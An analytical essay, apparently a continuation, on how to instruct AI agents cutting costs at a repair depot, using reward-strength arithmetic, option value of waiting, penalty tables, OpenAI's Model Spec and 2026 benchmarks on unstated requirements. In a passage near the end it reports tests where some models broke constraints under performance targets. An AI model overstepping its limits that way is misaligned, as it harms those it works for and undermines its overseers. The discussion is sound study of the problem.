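Here *b* is the strength of the reward for measured results and *v* is the strength of the values the agent has absorbed. If the two are equal, the agent ends at 8.94 and 4.47, which is worth 13.42. If *b* is a third of *v*, it ends at 8 and 6, which is worth 14 again. If *b* is a tenth of *v*, the result is within 0.02 of the best possible.

This suggests that head office should avoid telling a well-trained agent to cut costs by any means. But nobody can measure *b* and *v* in a real model, and a weak reward does not help with an agent that has absorbed little of what the company values.

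Capping the reward is another way to weaken it. If the score stops rising once efficiency reaches 7, the agent has no reason to push further, but it also has no reason to prefer one way of reaching 7 to another. Keeping the veteran and removing some waste would score the same as dismissing her and wasting the savings.

### The value of being able to decide later

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to build on a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be. Building is irreversible, while leaving the land alone keeps both choices open. They showed that if better information is coming, waiting has an extra value, even for someone who does not mind risk, that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

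The same reasoning applies to dismissing the veteran. Suppose it takes a year to check whether anyone else can diagnose the fault. The depot can dismiss her now and gain an average of $46,000 a year. Or it can keep her for that year and then dismiss her only if the check shows it is safe, which saves nothing in the first year but gains an average of $70,000 a year after that.

| Years that head office counts | Dismiss her now | Check for a year, then decide |
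|---|---|---|
| 2 | $92,000 | $70,000 |
| 3 | $138,000 | $140,000 |
| 5 | $230,000 | $280,000 |

Over five years, waiting for the check is worth $50,000 more than dismissing her now. An agent that compares dismissing her now only with keeping her forever would miss this, because it would calculate a gain of $230,000 against nothing. Head office could correct the comparison by charging the agent $280,000, the value of being able to decide later, for any dismissal before the check is finished. An ordinary impact penalty would still apply after everyone knew that the cut was safe.

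The agent's best choice depends heavily on how far ahead its score looks. If the score covers only the next two years, the agent does best by cutting at once. Waiting is also worthwhile only if it produces new information. A year of waiting without a check would lose an average of $46,000 in savings, and an agent that always expects better information next year would never cut anything.

The company can also make the cut easier to reverse by paying the veteran $20,000 a year to stay on call for rare faults. If she always answers, the depot saves $80,000 a year whether or not anyone else could do the diagnosis, which is more than it would gain from a free and perfect test. If she can help only half the time, the average gain falls to $53,000, which is still better than an ordinary dismissal. But the arrangement may not last, since she could take another job or become less familiar with the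 equipment.

### The objectives compared

The table compares objectives for the agent and also includes the on-call arrangement. The results are average yearly gains compared with keeping her in her job, before subtracting the cost of any test.

| Objective or arrangement | If the chance that only she can diagnose the fault is 30% | If it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Wages only | Dismisses her: $46,000 | Dismisses her: −$8,000 |
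| Wages and expected cost of faults | Dismisses her: $46,000 | Keeps her: $0 |
| The same, plus a $60,000 yearly penalty for dismissing her | Keeps her: $0 | Keeps her: $0 |
| Wages and expected cost of faults, with a perfect test | Decides by the result: $70,000 | Decides by the result: $40,000 |
| The same, with a test that is right 80% of the time | Decides by the result: $51,200 | Decides by the result: $22,400 |
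| Dismissal with a $20,000 on-call arrangement | $80,000 if she always answers, $53,000 if half the time | $80,000 if she always answers, $26,000 if half the time |

If there is a 30 percent chance that only the veteran can handle the fault, any penalty above $46,000 a year for cutting the job makes an agent that counts expected faults keep the veteran. In the other 70 percent of cases, someone else could have handled the fault, and the company pays $100,000 a year for protection it does not need. An agent that counts only wages would keep the veteran only if the penalty were above $100,000 a year, because it calculates that the cut saves that much.

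A test and a moderate penalty can work together. With a $60,000 penalty, the agent keeps the employee unless it has evidence that a colleague can diagnose the fault. If a test provides that evidence, the cut is worth $100,000 before the penalty, and the agent makes it. A penalty above $100,000 would block the cut whatever the test showed, so testing would be pointless.

An agent scored only on wages has no reason to test, even with permission, because nothing it could learn would change its score. Its objective also needs to include the losses its mistakes would cause.

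### How developers instruct agents now

Companies that use language-model agents rarely write a mathematical objective. They describe a task in ordinary words to a model whose developer has already trained it to behave in certain ways. OpenAI publishes its intentions for this training in a document called the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company's October 29, 2026 announcement of a revision, explains that models have to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

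OpenAI's revised Model Spec groups its guidance under five values. The first, which OpenAI calls the foundation, is faithfulness to human intent. The others are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and caring for those affected. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A new passage on context explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what people want.

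This is close to inverse reward design. If head office tells such a model to reduce the cost per repair, the model should treat the instruction as evidence of what head office wants, which presumably includes a depot that can still repair things. But faithfulness does not settle what the model should do about the veteran, because head office may have decided to stop serving old equipment, in which case it does want her dismissed.

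The Model Spec also limits how far a model should act on its own judgment. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* (March 2026) says the company wants models to follow a *chain of command* of OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people disagree with the result. The October revision keeps an updated version of this. A model that follows it could warn head office about the veteran, but should not normally refuse a lawful order to dismiss her after head office has considered the warning.

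In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the revision similar in philosophy and practice to the previous version, which he considers a solid document. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The depot would be a difficult case, because the instruction is legitimate and the harm is uncertain and years away.

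### Would a capable model work out what was left out?

If a model understands what a repair depot is for, it may not need a special objective. It could infer that head office cares about rare faults, find out who handles them and raise the matter before cutting anyone. Today's models can certainly explain that experienced staff can be hard to replace. Several tests from 2026 bear on whether they also act on this without being told.

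Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements. The simulated user's first instruction covered at most two of them, because the user did not know about the rest. An agent could discover every missing requirement from the project's code, records or test runs. In one example, a user whose checkout page keeps timing out asks for a feature that retries each payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that does just what the user asked will charge customers twice.

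When the instruction listed all the requirements, eight leading models completed 61 to 83 percent of the tasks at the first attempt. With the partial instruction, they completed 3 to 28 percent. When Liu and colleagues told models to treat the instruction as evidence, the models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements than when told to follow it literally. Asking three of the models to make a plan first did not raise their success rates.

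The models were better at responding to complaints than at anticipating them. After a failed attempt, the simulated user reported one bad consequence, and the models fixed 37 to 59 percent of these reported problems in the next round. They fixed at most 18 percent of the problems the user had not yet reported. If a depot learns about the veteran's value from a complaint, the expensive fault has already happened.

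In 21 of the 100 failed attempts that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent had run a test that showed the problem but never fixed it. The depot would probably be harder than these tasks, because much of the evidence there is in people's heads. The models already did worse on the research tasks, where they had to notice a requirement in the records, than on the software tasks, where running the program often exposed the mistake.

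Unstated limits cause similar trouble. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 simulated tasks based on the actions available on an iPhone. In one task, the user asked the model to delete old documents to free up space. A sensible assistant would understand that this excluded current projects and files with no backup. The best model met all the unstated requirements in 48.3 percent of the tasks. This understates how well models would do in ordinary use, because they kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed.

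*AM-Bench* (2026) found that when the limits on a task were unclear, agents complied with them less well and seldom asked for clarification. It advises users to state, before delegating a task, which information the agent may use, what it may do and which changes need approval. It did not test whether this advice works.

A model may identify what its principal cares about and still act against it under pressure. In Li and colleagues' tests of performance targets, some models broke a constraint and later judged their own actions unethical, so better understanding alone would not have prevented those violations.

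These tests do not show what the newest models would do, and none involved staff cuts. The gap could close quickly, since the models already succeed at most of the tasks when given the requirements. For now, a company takes a large risk if it relies on an agent to work out an important requirement that the company could have stated in one sentence.

### An instruction for the depot

Head office could put several of the remedies into ordinary words:

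> Reduce the total cost of running the depot over the next five years. Count wages, parts, delays, compensation and the expected cost of rare faults. The depot must remain able to repair every type of machine our customers still use. Before you propose to dismiss or reassign anyone, ask colleagues what they consult that person about, and arrange for someone else to try repairing a fault that person usually handles. If you are still unsure, propose a step we can reverse. A manager must approve every dismissal, and you must tell that manager what you could not find out.

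The five-year period gives the agent time to benefit from a test, and the expected cost of faults gives it a reason to run one. The sentence about customers' machines matters because it depends on a fact the agent can check. If customers have replaced their old equipment, the sentence rightly does not protect the veteran. Head office would still have to block the agent's access to dismissals in the payroll system, since an instruction alone is not a hard limit.

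Nobody has tested an instruction like this one. The simulated pair of depots described earlier, with identical dashboards but different customers, could test it. An agent given the instruction should keep the veteran, or arrange to call on her, at the depot where the old machines are still in use and only she can repair them, and let her go at the depot where the machines are gone. If it kept her at both, the instruction would have made the agent more cautious but no better informed.
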